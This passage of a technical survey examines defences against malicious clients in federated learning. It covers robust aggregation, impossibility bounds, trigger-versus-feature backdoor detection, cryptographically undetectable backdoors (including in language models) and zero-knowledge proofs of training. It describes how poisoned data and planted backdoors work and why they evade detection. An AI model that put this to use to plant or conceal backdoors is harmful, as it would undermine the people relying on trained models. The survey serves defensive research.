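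An accuracy of 80% also overstates how well the model learned the digits. The test images had the same imbalance as the training images, so the three most common digits made up about 87% of them. A model can score 80% by learning only the two or three most common digits, and Karimireddy and colleagues interpret the result this way.

In a further test with 20 clients, a few malicious clients trained on flipped labels, and Krum chose a malicious client's update almost every time. The attackers had access to the whole dataset, while each honest client had examples of only one or two digits. This may have made the attackers' updates look more typical than the honest clients' updates.

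Centred clipping did well throughout. It starts from a guess at the average and moves that guess towards each update by at most a set distance, so every client keeps some influence. The server has to choose the distance, and the right value depends on how much benign updates differ.

### Bucketing

Bucketing adds one step before any of these rules. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into small buckets, and averages the updates in each bucket. It then applies the rule to these averages, which differ less from one another than the original updates did.

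For example, suppose six benign clients send 0 and four send 1. The average is 0.4, but the median is 0, so the four clients' updates don't affect it. Buckets of two give five bucket averages, each 0, 0.5 or 1. Their median is 0.5 in 200 of the 210 ways to place the four 1s.

However, one malicious update spoils its whole bucket. If two of ten clients are malicious, they can spoil two of the five buckets, which raises the malicious share from 20% to 40%. In general, buckets of size $s$ divide the typical squared distance between benign inputs by $s$ and can multiply the malicious share by $s$. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that with a suitable $s$, Krum and the geometric median come as close to the benign average as any rule can, up to a constant. The malicious share must be below a quarter for Krum and below half for the geometric median.

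In experiments, buckets of two restored most of the accuracy that the geometric median had lost. They helped Krum much less against mimics, where its accuracy was only 53%.

Bucketing also needs enough clients. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) points out that the number of buckets must be more than twice the number of attackers. With two hospitals per bucket, four hospitals can't tolerate any attackers, and six can tolerate only one.

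The two-worlds argument applies to every aggregation rule, including bucketing. If eight clients send 0 and two send 1, and the server averages the updates in buckets of two, the median of the bucket averages is 0 however the server shuffles the updates. That is the right answer if the two clients that sent 1 are malicious and the wrong one if they are benign. Mixing updates also does not help the server identify who sent a bad one.

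Plain averaging matched or beat every robust rule in the table, which fits the earlier result of Peng and colleagues on clients with wrong labels. They also prove that the error of the plain average in that setting is within a constant factor of the best possible.

### When one model fits every benign client

The lower bound depends on benign clients disagreeing about the best parameters. At $x = 0.2$, the optimum for all ten clients in the example, the eight ordinary ones have a gradient of 0.2 and the other two have −0.8. Karimireddy and colleagues observe that this need not happen if the model is overparameterised, meaning that it has enough parameters to fit all the training data. They replace the limit $\zeta^2$ with the condition

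$$\text{average over benign } i \text{ of } \|\nabla f_i(x)-\nabla f(x)\|^2 \le B^2\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 \quad\text{for every } x.$$

At the optimum, $\nabla f(x)$ is zero, so every benign client's gradient must be zero too. The same model is therefore optimal for every benign client.

Clients can still differ under this condition. Suppose half the benign clients have the loss $x^2/2$ and half have $3x^2/2$. Their gradients are $x$ and $3x$, the average is $2x$, and each client's gradient differs from the average by $x$, so $B^2$ is 1/4. Both losses are minimized at $x = 0$, and the difference between the gradients shrinks to zero as training approaches that point.

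The theorem then guarantees that training can bring the benign gradient as close to zero as desired, despite the attackers, if $B^2 < 1/(60c\delta)$, where $c$ is a constant that depends on the aggregation rule. With $c = 1$ and 20% malicious clients, $B^2$ would have to be below 1/12, and even the mild example above does not meet that condition.

Much of the strictness comes from the proof. When clients send exact gradients, Allouah and colleagues require only that $\kappa B^2 < 1$, where $\kappa$ measures how far attackers can move the aggregation rule's output. For $f$ malicious clients out of $n$, the lowest possible $\kappa$ is $f/(n-2f)$. With 20% malicious clients this is 1/3, so a rule that achieves it would satisfy this condition for any $B^2$ below 3.

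A model may also fit nearly all benign clients but not quite all. Allouah and colleagues cover this case by allowing the benign gradients to differ by $G^2 + B^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$. Here $G^2$ is at least as large as the disagreement that remains at the optimum. With $\delta$ again as the malicious share, they prove that every algorithm has an excess loss of at least

$$\frac{\delta\,G^2}{8\mu\,\bigl(1-(2+B^2)\,\delta\bigr)}$$

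in the worst case. If $G$ is positive and the malicious share reaches $1/(2+B^2)$, no algorithm can guarantee anything. Raising $B^2$ from 0 to 2 lowers that limit from a half to a quarter. If 20% of the clients are malicious, it also triples the minimum error.

Allouah and colleagues found a similar limit in an experiment on MNIST. Ten honest clients each held images of a single digit, and between one and nine malicious clients reversed the sign of their gradients. All four robust rules tested failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious.

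Whether large networks satisfy the condition depends on how the clients differ. A network can fit both one hospital's healthy scans and another's tumours, but no model can fit two different labels for the same scan. Real scans are never identical, so a large enough network might memorise each hospital's labels, but it would also learn the errors. Karimireddy and colleagues found that $B^2$ fell as they widened their network, which supports their reply, although they tested only MNIST.

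The condition is also of little help against backdoors. An overparameterised network has many parameter settings that fit all the benign data, and some of them may also assign the attacker's label to images containing the trigger. A theorem about the benign clients' loss can't rule out those settings. Karimireddy and colleagues say they are concerned with overall accuracy and treat backdoors as a separate open problem.

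The condition also does not guarantee that the server can identify attackers. Late in training, the benign updates are close to zero, so a large malicious update stands out. But an attacker can shrink its updates too, and a data poisoner's updates will shrink on their own once the model fits the poisoned data.

### Once half the clients are malicious

If at least half the clients are malicious, no algorithm can protect the model using only the clients' reports, even if all the benign clients have identical data. Suppose five clients report 0 and five report 1,000. Either group could be the benign one, so no algorithm can identify the malicious group better than chance, and any estimate is off by at least 500 in one of the two cases. Replacing 1,000 with a larger number can make this error as large as the attacker likes.

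Farhadkhani and colleagues prove a version of this limit for data poisoning in personalised federated learning. They measure an algorithm's error relative to the largest disagreement between benign users. If half the users are malicious and the benign half agree completely, a useful guarantee would require zero error whichever half is benign, which is impossible.

FLTrust has a guarantee for any number of malicious clients. This is consistent with this result because FLTrust's server holds its own clean data, which it can use to tell which of the two groups is benign.

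### Adding privacy

*Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, November 2026) gives a bound that combines the effects of heterogeneity and privacy. It considers a trusted server that must limit what its published models reveal about any client. The server adds noise so that changing one benign client's entire dataset can raise the probability of any published outcome by at most a factor of $e^\epsilon$, plus a small probability $p$.

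For a model with $d$ parameters, they prove that the expected squared gradient is at least of the order

$$\frac{f}{n}\,G^2 + \left(1+\frac{f}{n}\right)\frac{d\,G^2\ln(1/p)}{\epsilon^2(n-f)^2}.$$

The first term is the error caused by attackers who can pass for unusual clients, and the second is the error from protecting privacy, which attackers increase. Suppose 250 of 1,000 clients are malicious, with $\epsilon$ close to 1 and $p = 0.00001$. Ignoring constants, the two terms are equal at about 10,000 parameters, and the second is larger in models with more parameters. For strongly convex losses, Xiang and colleagues give an algorithm that nearly matches the bound.

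Both terms contain $G^2$, so the bound is zero when one model fits every benign client perfectly. Xiang and colleagues remark that malicious clients then can't deviate without becoming outliers, which is true if all benign gradients are identical but too strong if they agree only at the optimum. In the example with gradients $x$ and $3x$, a malicious client can send $2x$, which lies between the benign gradients, at any point in training.

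Their definition of privacy covers everything the server publishes, which would include a list of accused clients. Suppose $\epsilon = 1$ and an honest client with ordinary data has a 1% chance of appearing on the list. However unusual its data, that chance could rise to at most about 2.7%. A data poisoner sends exactly what an honest client with the same dataset would send, so the same limit applies to the poisoner. The server could identify more attackers only by weakening the privacy guarantee or keeping its accusations secret.

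### What benign clients lose

*Attack of the Tails* (2020) describes an experiment that resembles the two worlds. An attacker and ten honest clients all had photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which do not appear in CIFAR-10. The attacker labelled them "truck" and the honest clients labelled them correctly. Krum never selected an update from any of the eleven. Multi-Krum, which averages several updates, accepted some from the honest clients, but only when several clients with these photographs took part in the same round.

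In a second experiment, 90 clients had similar data, but one honest client also had 588 correctly labelled photographs of planes from WOW Airlines. Krum rejected both the attacker and this client, and the final model recognised the WOW planes poorly. Without a defence, the model recognised them better but also learned the backdoor.

The clients that lose influence are not always small. Malkani tested robust rules by training linear models on three real hospital datasets. The table shows results with no attackers, although the server guards against one. An influence of 1 means a hospital counts as much as it would in a plain average. Scores are percentages, but they are comparable only within a row because each dataset uses a different measure.

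| Data | Hospital or region with the least influence under the median | Its influence | Score with plain average | Score with median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, 4 hospitals | Switzerland, the smallest | 0.49 | 70.9 | 72.8 |
| Breast cancer survival, 6 regions | US South, the third largest | 0.64 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| Skin lesions, 6 centres | Centre 0, the largest | 0.48 | 49.6 | 44.3 |

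The median and similar rules tended to discount whichever hospital's updates lay furthest from the rest. This did no harm on the heart data, where even the worst-served hospital did better with the median than with plain averaging. On the skin data, the rules discounted the centre with 53% of the training images. The smallest centre gained influence, and accuracy there rose from 77% to 91% with the geometric median. As on MNIST, centred clipping barely reduced accuracy when nobody attacked.

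Weighting hospitals by the size of their data can make matters worse. If one hospital holds more than half the data, a weighted median returns that hospital's update. On the skin data, accuracy at the second-largest centre was 74% with a weighted average but 43% with a weighted median. The five smaller centres would have lost less than one percentage point of accuracy by leaving the federation.

Training methods meant to help disadvantaged clients can also make them look suspicious. *FUSE* (2026) considers a form of training that enlarges the updates of clients whose data the model handles badly. A server that checks only the size of updates can't distinguish this legitimate enlargement from an attacker scaling up its update. The paper's proposed solution requires a small set of trusted, labelled data, which the server may not have.

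Malkani also compared training with a hospital attacking, with the same hospital behaving honestly, and without it. Excluding the largest skin centre when it was honest lowered accuracy by 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points under the main unweighted robust rules. Letting it attack lowered accuracy by only 2.3 to 3.8 points compared with excluding it. To maximise accuracy, the server should therefore exclude the centre only if the probability that it is attacking exceeds roughly 66% to 80%, depending on the rule.

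On the heart data with median aggregation, excluding the largest hospital lowered accuracy by 19 points, while its attacks did no measurable damage on average, so excluding it would not have been worthwhile even if it were certainly guilty. These figures cover attacks on general accuracy, and a backdoor could justify exclusion at a much lower probability of guilt. A mistaken exclusion also harms the accused hospital directly. In the most extreme case on the heart data, a hospital left out of training lost 34 points of accuracy on its own patients.

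## Whether a backdoor differs from a natural feature of the data

A rare but natural pattern in the data can look like a backdoor trigger, just as an honest client with rare data can look malicious. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a model learns triggers and natural patterns in the same way, so nobody can detect backdoors in general without assuming something about the data or the attack. Their argument is about examples in a single training set. A federated server sees less of the data than they assume, but it can compare clients.

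### Triggers as features

The first premise is that a trigger is a feature, meaning any property that an input either has or lacks, such as cat ears, grass or a small red square. If every image with a red square is labeled "dog", a model learns to associate red squares with "dog" just as it learns to associate certain ears with "cat".

The second premise is that natural features can act as triggers. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and kept the label "cat". Models trained on these pictures tended to answer "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. A cat in a hat is a plausible photograph with a correct label, so inspecting the picture and its label doesn't reveal the attack.

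A second demonstration used unmodified training data. Adding a tennis ball to a test image was enough to make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball". Earlier work cited in the same paper found that deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10 models.

The conclusion follows if the detector sees only the training set. It should flag the hats if an attacker pasted them in, but not if the cats were wearing them when photographed. If both cases produce the same dataset, no detector can tell which one occurred. Knowing how often cats wear hats in clean data would help, but nobody has such frequencies for photographs in general.

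This argument relies on examples, with no theorem or error bound to support it. The tennis ball is a weak example because a picture with a tennis ball in it does contain a tennis ball, so the model's answer is arguably right. The hat is more convincing, since a horse in a hat is not a cat. The argument doesn't rule out detectors that use knowledge of the data. For example, a tool that detects crudely pasted objects might catch the hats by using knowledge of what real photographs look like.

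### What existing defences assume

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by the assumption each one makes, and give a way for each assumption to fail.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples lie apart from clean ones in the network's internal representation | An attacker who knows the defence can design poison that mixes with the clean examples |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small size | A hat is large but doesn't look like a trigger |
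| Poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean inputs | Poisoned examples with correct labels can improve it |
| Features that appear in more examples than the attacker can poison are enough for an accurate model | Many useful features appear in only a few examples |

The last assumption underlies methods that train many models on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote, as FLCert does with groups of clients. The certificate holds whether or not the assumption is true. But if accuracy depends on rare features, models trained on small parts of the data will be poor, and the votes will be too close to certify much.

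### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Because some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, an assumption tied to the attack's success.

To measure strength, they train many models on random subsets of the training set. For a feature $\phi$, let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average margin on examples with that feature, among models whose training subset contained exactly $k$ such examples but not the example being tested. The margin is the model's score for the example's label minus its highest score for any other label. A poisoned example carries the attacker's label, so a high margin there means that the backdoor works. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

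$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

Suppose the average margin on images with a red square is −2.00 after training on 300 such images and −1.98 after training on 301. The red square's strength at 300 images is then 0.02.

Now let $p$ of the $n$ training examples be poisoned, and let each subset contain a share $\alpha$ of the data, so that it holds about $\alpha p$ poisoned examples. The assumption is that

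$$s_{\text{trigger}}(\alpha p) \ge s_\phi(\alpha p) + \delta$$

for some $\delta > 0$ and every other feature $\phi$ that appears in exactly $p$ examples.

A successful backdoor fails without poisoned examples and works well with all $p$ of them, so the margin must rise steeply somewhere in between. This is the argument for the assumption, but the rise need not happen at $\alpha p$, where the assumption requires it.

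A natural feature might also be stronger than the planted one. Khaddaj and colleagues mention a rare dog breed, where adding one more picture quickly improves accuracy on that breed. They answer that a stronger natural feature would make a better trigger than the planted one, so there would be no reason for a defence to single out the planted one. That is reasonable if the defence is meant to remove whatever an attacker could exploit, but a defence meant to identify malicious clients would wrongly blame the client whose data contains the rare breed.

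### Recovering the poisoned examples

Nobody can measure the strength of every possible feature directly. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore use datamodels, which are linear formulas that predict a model's output from the list of examples it trained on. For each example $z$ and training subset $S'$,

$$\text{expected margin on } z \;\approx\; \sum_{i\in S'} w_{z,i},$$

where the weight $w_{z,i}$ estimates how much including example $i$ changes the margin on $z$. The second assumption is that the mean squared error of this formula is at most $\varepsilon$.

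The weights give an estimate of strength for any set $V$ of $p$ examples:

$$\hat{s}(V) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{z\in V}\left(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i\in V} w_{z,i} - \frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{i\notin V} w_{z,i}\right).$$

The bracket is the average weight of examples inside the set minus the average weight of those outside it. All subsets have the same size, so including one more example with the feature means leaving out one without it. The estimate differs from the true strength by at most $C\varepsilon^{1/2}n^{1/4}$, where $C$ is a constant.

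The theorem is that if

$$\delta > 2pC\varepsilon^{1/2}n^{1/4},$$

the set with the highest estimated strength is exactly the set of poisoned examples. The proof compares the poisoned set with any other set. In the worst case the estimate is too low for the first and too high for the second, so the true lead has to exceed both errors together. The factor $p$ appears because the proof treats $\delta$ as a difference between totals over $p$ examples. The assumption is about averages, for which a lead of $2C\varepsilon^{1/2}n^{1/4}$ is enough.

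Even the smaller lead is hard to achieve, because any set of $p$ examples counts as a feature here, including the poisoned set with one member replaced by a clean example. Suppose 750 poisoned examples each raise the margin on every poisoned example by 0.02, and all other weights are zero. The poisoned set then has a strength of 0.02. Replacing one member with a clean example lowers that by only about 0.3%, so $\delta$ can be no larger than about 0.00005. Khaddaj and colleagues note that one could restrict the theorem to a class of valid features, which might exclude such near-copies, but someone would then have to define that class.

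### Tests with 100,000 models

Khaddaj and colleagues tested the assumptions in eight settings on CIFAR-10, with 1.5% to 10% of the training images poisoned. In each setting they trained 100,000 models, usually on random halves of the data.

They first used the true list of poisoned images to estimate the trigger's strength at every training image, then checked whether the poisoned images ranked above the clean ones. The score is the probability, in percent, that a randomly chosen poisoned image ranks above a randomly chosen clean one, so 50 is no better than chance. Seven of the eight settings scored between 97.0 and 99.9, and the other scored 60.9.

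In that setting 5% of the images, or 2,500, were poisoned, and a random half of the data contained about 1,250 of them. That was enough for the models to learn the backdoor, so one more poisoned image changed almost nothing and the measured strength was close to zero. With subsets of 30%, which contained about 750 poisoned images, the score rose to 99.3.

The attack was the same in both runs, so whether the assumption holds depends on the defender's choice of subset size as well as on the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues found the problem by plotting the strength of a backdoor they had planted themselves. A real defender could try several subset sizes but wouldn't have this plot to help identify the right one.

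These scores test the assumption using a list of the poisoned images, and finding the images without that list is harder. The exact search requires the number of poisoned examples and is NP-hard, so most computer scientists believe no fast method can solve every case. Khaddaj and colleagues instead guess several values of $p$, run 1,000 greedy searches for each, and score every image by how often it appears in the results. These scores ranged from 74.4 to 95.5.

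That was accurate enough to protect the model. In the setting with the lowest score, removing the 10% of images with the highest scores and retraining raised accuracy on triggered images from 49.6% to 84.1%, and lowered accuracy on clean images from 86.4% to 84.8%. But the defence removed 5,000 images when only 750 were poisoned, so at least 85% of the removed images were clean. Removing them reduces accuracy only slightly, but a list of suspects with that error rate would be useless.

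### From examples to clients

A data poisoner follows the prescribed algorithm, so its updates can't reveal more about where its data came from than the data themselves would. Let $P$ be the distribution of an honest client's dataset, $Q$ the distribution of a poisoner's, and $T$ the training algorithm. Then

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(T(P),T(Q)\big) \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q),$$

because anyone who held the data could compute the update and apply the same test to it. The inequality also covers all rounds together, provided that the other clients' data and the server's choices don't depend on whether this client is honest, except through its updates. By the earlier bound on error rates, no test on a client's updates can beat guessing if a poisoner's cats in hats have the same distribution as an honest client's.

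Khaddaj and colleagues consider one pooled dataset whose examples have no owners, whereas a federated server receives each update from an identified client. Suppose 100 clients hold 500 images each, and 1% of the 50,000 images show hats. If the clients all draw their images from one distribution, each has about five hat images, and a given client has a 0.7% chance of having none. If 20 clients instead hold 25 hat images each and the other 80 hold none, chance is not a credible explanation for the split, even though the pooled dataset could be the same in both cases.

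The argument about features does not prove that identifying malicious clients is impossible. A server that could infer these counts from the updates could flag the 20 clients as suspicious if honest clients were known to share one distribution. Without that knowledge, the server could not rule out that the 20 are honest customers of the same pet-costume shop. Comparing clients shows that they differ, but classifying any of them as malicious also requires an assumption about how much honest clients can differ.

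Comparing clients also works poorly if only the attacker has the relevant kind of data. The Southwest Airlines backdoor in *Attack of the Tails* became less effective as honest clients received more of the airline photographs with correct labels, though it still worked fairly well when they held half. A server might detect that clients disagree about the label when the photographs are spread across them, but if the attacker holds all the photographs, there is no honest label to compare with.

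A report of a misclassified input contains information that the updates lack, namely a person's judgment that the model's answer is wrong. FLForensics uses such reports to identify which clients taught the model to associate hats with "cat", without having to determine whether hats are a natural feature of the data. But an honest owner of cats in hats taught the model the same association, so this doesn't establish who meant to cause the error.

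### The difficulty of finding a backdoor in a model

*Attack of the Tails* contains three theoretical results about backdoors in a finished model. These results hold only under narrow conditions, though they are often cited to argue that detection is hopeless.

The first connects backdoors to adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker changes slightly so that a model misclassifies them. It covers fully connected networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, and weight matrices of norm at most 1. Suppose changes of size at most $\varepsilon$ can give each of $m$ target inputs the attacker's label. Suppose also that at some layer the network's internal representations of all the clean and target inputs are linearly independent. Changing that layer's weights by at most

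$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{m}}{\rho}$$

then gives the unmodified target inputs the attacker's labels and leaves the output on every listed clean input unchanged. Here $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of representations, which is close to zero if some of them are nearly redundant.

Linear independence requires the representation to have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, so 50,000 training images require at least 50,000 dimensions. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist near the original ones, not that an attacker who controls a few clients can make federated training reach them.

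The second result is that detecting a backdoor is NP-hard, where detection means deciding whether a ReLU network $f$ equals a given reference function $g$ at every point of the cube $[0,1]^n$. The proof turns a logical formula into a network that outputs zero everywhere if and only if the formula has no solution, then takes the zero function as the reference. So no fast method works for all networks unless all NP problems have fast solutions, but the result doesn't show that typical trained networks are hard to check.

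Exact equality with a function that labels every possible image correctly is also the wrong test in practice. A defender who had that function would not need to train a model, and since any real classifier makes some mistakes, the test would almost always label it "backdoored".

The third result concerns methods that use only a network's outputs and gradients. It describes two functions whose values and gradients are zero everywhere except in a small region, so a search that starts outside the region has no information about where it is. The published proof defines the region as the points whose coordinates average at least 1/2 and incorrectly bounds its probability under uniform data by $e^{-n/2}$. By symmetry, the probability is 1/2. Raising the threshold to 3/4 repairs the proof, because Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the probability by $e^{-n/8}$. For a digit image with 784 pixels,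 that bound is about $10^{-43}$.

The repaired result applies to uniformly random inputs and an almost completely flat function. Real images are not uniformly random, and a defender could start the search from them. A defender who could read the weights would also find this backdoor immediately, because the function has a single neuron.

### Cryptographic undetectability

A stronger claim is that no efficient method can find the backdoor, even with full access to the weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave the first precise definition, in which an attacker trains a classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, the attacker can change the classifier's answer by altering an input within a small fixed limit.

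The definition of undetectability compares the backdoored classifier $\tilde{h}$ with a classifier $h$ from an honest training method. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every data distribution and every test $A$ that runs in polynomial time,

$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde{h})=1]\big|$$

shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$, where $n$ is a measure of the problem's size. Unlike total variation distance, this definition considers only efficient tests. In the black-box version the test can only query the classifier. In the white-box version it receives the complete description, including the weights.

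Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, then black-box undetectable backdoors exist for every training method. They proved the white-box version for two simple kinds of model with random features.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to any training method followed by obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. Models without a backdoor must be obfuscated too. Cryptographers have candidate methods for the required type of obfuscation, but these are far too slow for practical use.

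Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, consider pre-trained image classifiers like those people download from public repositories. Such a classifier has one fixed set of weights, and there is no known distribution of honest weights to compare it with. They therefore compare the backdoored classifier with the clean one after adding random noise to some of the clean one's weights. If the clean classifier's top label scores far enough above the others, the noise doesn't change its answers, so a sound detector should also accept the noisy version. They prove that an efficient test's advantage in distinguishing the noisy clean model from the backdoored one tends to zero as the layers get wider.

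In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove a stronger result for a narrower class of networks. They bound the total variation distance itself, so even a test with unlimited computing power can't reliably detect the backdoor. If the first layer compresses 10,000 inputs to 100, the distance is on the order of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, their backdoor lets the attacker find pairs of distant inputs that the model treats as nearly identical, rather than give an input a chosen label.

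| Result | Models covered | Access to the model | Assumptions for undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Any | Queries only | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | Random Fourier features, and random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Full | Certain lattice problems are hard for the first, and sparse PCA (finding a faint sparse pattern in random data) for the second |
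| Kalavasis and colleagues | Neural networks obfuscated after training | Full | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers that end in fully connected layers | Full | Sparse PCA is hard, and the leading label is far enough ahead |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Networks with a fixed random first layer, later layers that roughly preserve distances, and whole-number inputs | Full | None beyond the limits on the models |

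The result for pre-trained classifiers is closest to current practice, but the experiments don't fully match the theory. The attack lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 to about 8 points. If the noisy reference models give the same answers as the original, a tester who knows the original's accuracy could use an 8-point drop to distinguish the backdoored model from the reference models. The three existing detectors that Choudhary and colleagues tested did little better than chance, with an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

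### Backdoors planted through data alone

The attackers in these theorems control the whole training process, its random numbers or the final weights. A client that only poisons its data has much less control. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that data poisoning probably can't produce undetectable backdoors, because existing statistical methods find traces of it. This is evidence but not proof, since an attacker can remove the traces that a known detector looks for, as Khaddaj and colleagues point out.

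Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker cannot use the labels of poisoned examples alone to install a backdoor whose trigger rule is too hard to learn from examples. If an attacker installs a secret rule for which inputs are triggers only through these labels, the training procedure has learned the rule from the poisoned examples. A defender with the same number of correctly labelled examples from the same distribution can therefore learn the rule by running the same procedure.

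Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about sequences of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position, the attacker's models separated triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 positions using secret weights, both stayed near 50%, so the defender could not detect the rule, but the attacker had also failed to install it.

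A federated server can't easily use this result. It has no inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and repeating the original training would require the clients' data. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs or write their own updates. It addresses recovering the rule from labelled examples, which is a different task from detecting that a model has a backdoor.

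### A backdoored model and the client behind it

Finding a backdoor in a model doesn't identify the client that planted it, as in the earlier case where two clients plant the same backdoor. A malicious client may also leave no backdoor, as in the failed attack with the 2×2 trigger.

A server may be able to identify a malicious client even if nobody can detect the backdoor in the finished model. In the cryptographic definitions, the detector gets one trained model, or the ability to query it. A federated server also has the starting model and, without secure aggregation, every client's update in every round. A change that is undetectable in the final weights might be obvious in the round when one client out of 100 sent it. The theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues, and later theorems that follow them, therefore don't rule out identifying clients.

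To rule it out, a theorem would have to compare everything the server sees when the client is malicious with everything it sees when the client is honest. The inequality for $P$ and $Q$ is already such a theorem for a poisoner whose dataset could equally have come from an honest client, and it requires no cryptography. If the client invents its updates, the answer also depends on whether the server can check that they came from a dataset.

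## Proving that a client broke the protocol

Under the protocol definition, a client is honest if it sends what the prescribed algorithm produces from its data. A server that can check how a client computed its update can therefore prove that the client broke the protocol, even when the update looks ordinary. The server needs evidence beyond the updates themselves, such as another machine's result for the same calculation, a cryptographic proof or a public record of what each client sent.

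### Giving several workers the same calculation

*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) studies training on a cluster of computers, where the server hands out the training examples. It defines a worker as adversarial if the worker does not return the prescribed gradient for the examples it received.

Suppose the server gives three workers the same examples, for which the correct gradient is 0.9. Two workers send 0.9 and the third sends 0.8. If at most one worker lies, the server knows that 0.9 is correct and that the third worker lied. The server can detect even a tiny lie because the examples have only one correct gradient. If the workers had different data, an honest one might well send 0.8.

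With two copies, the server could detect that one worker was wrong but couldn't identify which. With three copies, two liars who both sent 0.8 would outvote the honest worker, and the server would wrongly identify that worker as the liar. In general, $s$ liars require $2s+1$ copies of each gradient, so that honest workers always outnumber them. Chen and colleagues prove that any scheme that always recovers the correct total needs at least this many copies.

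They also give a scheme in which no two workers have the same set of examples. The gradients are arranged in a circle, and each worker computes $2s+1$ neighbouring ones and sends a single weighted sum of them. The weights are chosen so that certain combinations of all the workers' messages equal zero if every worker is honest. Otherwise, the combinations depend only on the errors that dishonest workers introduced, and the server can use them to locate those workers as an error-correcting code locates damaged symbols. If at most $s$ workers are dishonest, the server identifies exactly those workers with probability 1.

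The extra copies raised the computing time per step for a large image classifier from 1.6 seconds to about 21 when five of the 45 workers sent false results. A whole step, including communication, took 68 seconds, compared with 30 for plain averaging and 254 for the geometric median, which is slow to calculate on large models.

This method doesn't work in federated learning because only the hospital that holds a set of scans can compute their gradient. Each hospital would have to share its private scans with two others to tolerate one liar, and with ten others to tolerate five. Repeating the calculation also doesn't protect against bad data. If the shared examples include scans with a white square and the false label "healthy", every copy of the calculation will produce the same poisoned gradient.

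### Proofs of training

A client can also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it trained correctly. *ZKBoost* (2026), which applies the idea to decision trees, defines a proof of training by three properties. An honest client can always produce a valid proof, a client that produces a valid proof must know a dataset that yields the model, and the proof reveals nothing else about the data or the model.

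1. Before training, client $i$ sends a commitment $c_i$ to its dataset. This is a short code that hides the data, and the client can't later match it to a different dataset.
2. In each round, the server sends the global model $w_t$ and a random seed $r_t$, which fixes the order of the training examples.
3. The client trains and sends its update $g_t^{(i)}$, with a proof that it knows a dataset $D$ and a secret number $o$ for which

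$$\mathrm{Com}(D,o)=c_i \quad\text{and}\quad g_t^{(i)}=\mathrm{Train}(w_t,D,r_t)-w_t.$$

4. The server checks the proof and rejects the update if the proof is invalid.

Under the protocol definition, the false positive rate is then zero and the false negative rate is negligible. This holds for any number of malicious clients and however much the hospitals' data differ, as long as the cryptography is secure. None of the statistical theorems gives a guarantee this strong. A client that sends no proof may have crashed, so the server can exclude it but can't conclude that it is malicious.

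Checking a proof takes much less work than repeating the training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains one of the main techniques, called sumcheck. Most of the work in training is multiplying matrices, and each entry of a product is a sum. Sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of $2^n$ terms to $n$ short rounds, so a sum of a million terms takes about 20. In each round, the checker sends a random number and the prover must give a consistent answer. A false total is overwhelmingly likely to lead to a contradiction.

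The six example clients from the earlier comparison of definitions would fare as follows.

| Client | Can it prove its update? |
|---|---|
| Screening centre with mostly healthy scans | Yes |
| Clinic that overlooks many tumours | Yes |
| Client whose software reverses the sign | No |
| Data poisoner | Yes |
| Copier | No, because it doesn't know the other hospital's data |
| Occasional attacker | Not if it switches datasets between rounds |

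Training proofs also limit what an attacker can do. The malicious client that sent −8.8 in the earlier averaging example could send that update only if some dataset produced it, and the client would have to choose the dataset before training began. This rules out the attack by Bouaziz and colleagues in which the poisoned images change at every step, as well as the cryptographically undetectable backdoors, which require the attacker to control the weights or the random numbers. The limit is weaker in linear regression, where a single extreme example can produce a huge gradient, so the client should also have to prove that its data lie within a permitted range.

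### The cost of a proof

The main obstacle is the time clients need to produce the proofs. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per training step for an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a later system called Kaizen needs about 15 minutes per step for the image classifier VGG-11. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) estimates that proving a full training run of VGG-11 would take 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years.

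A federated client does less training than that. In Jia and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a client takes about eight training steps in each of 1,500 rounds, or about 12,000 in total. Proving all of these steps would take under four hours at zkDL's speed and about four months at Kaizen's.

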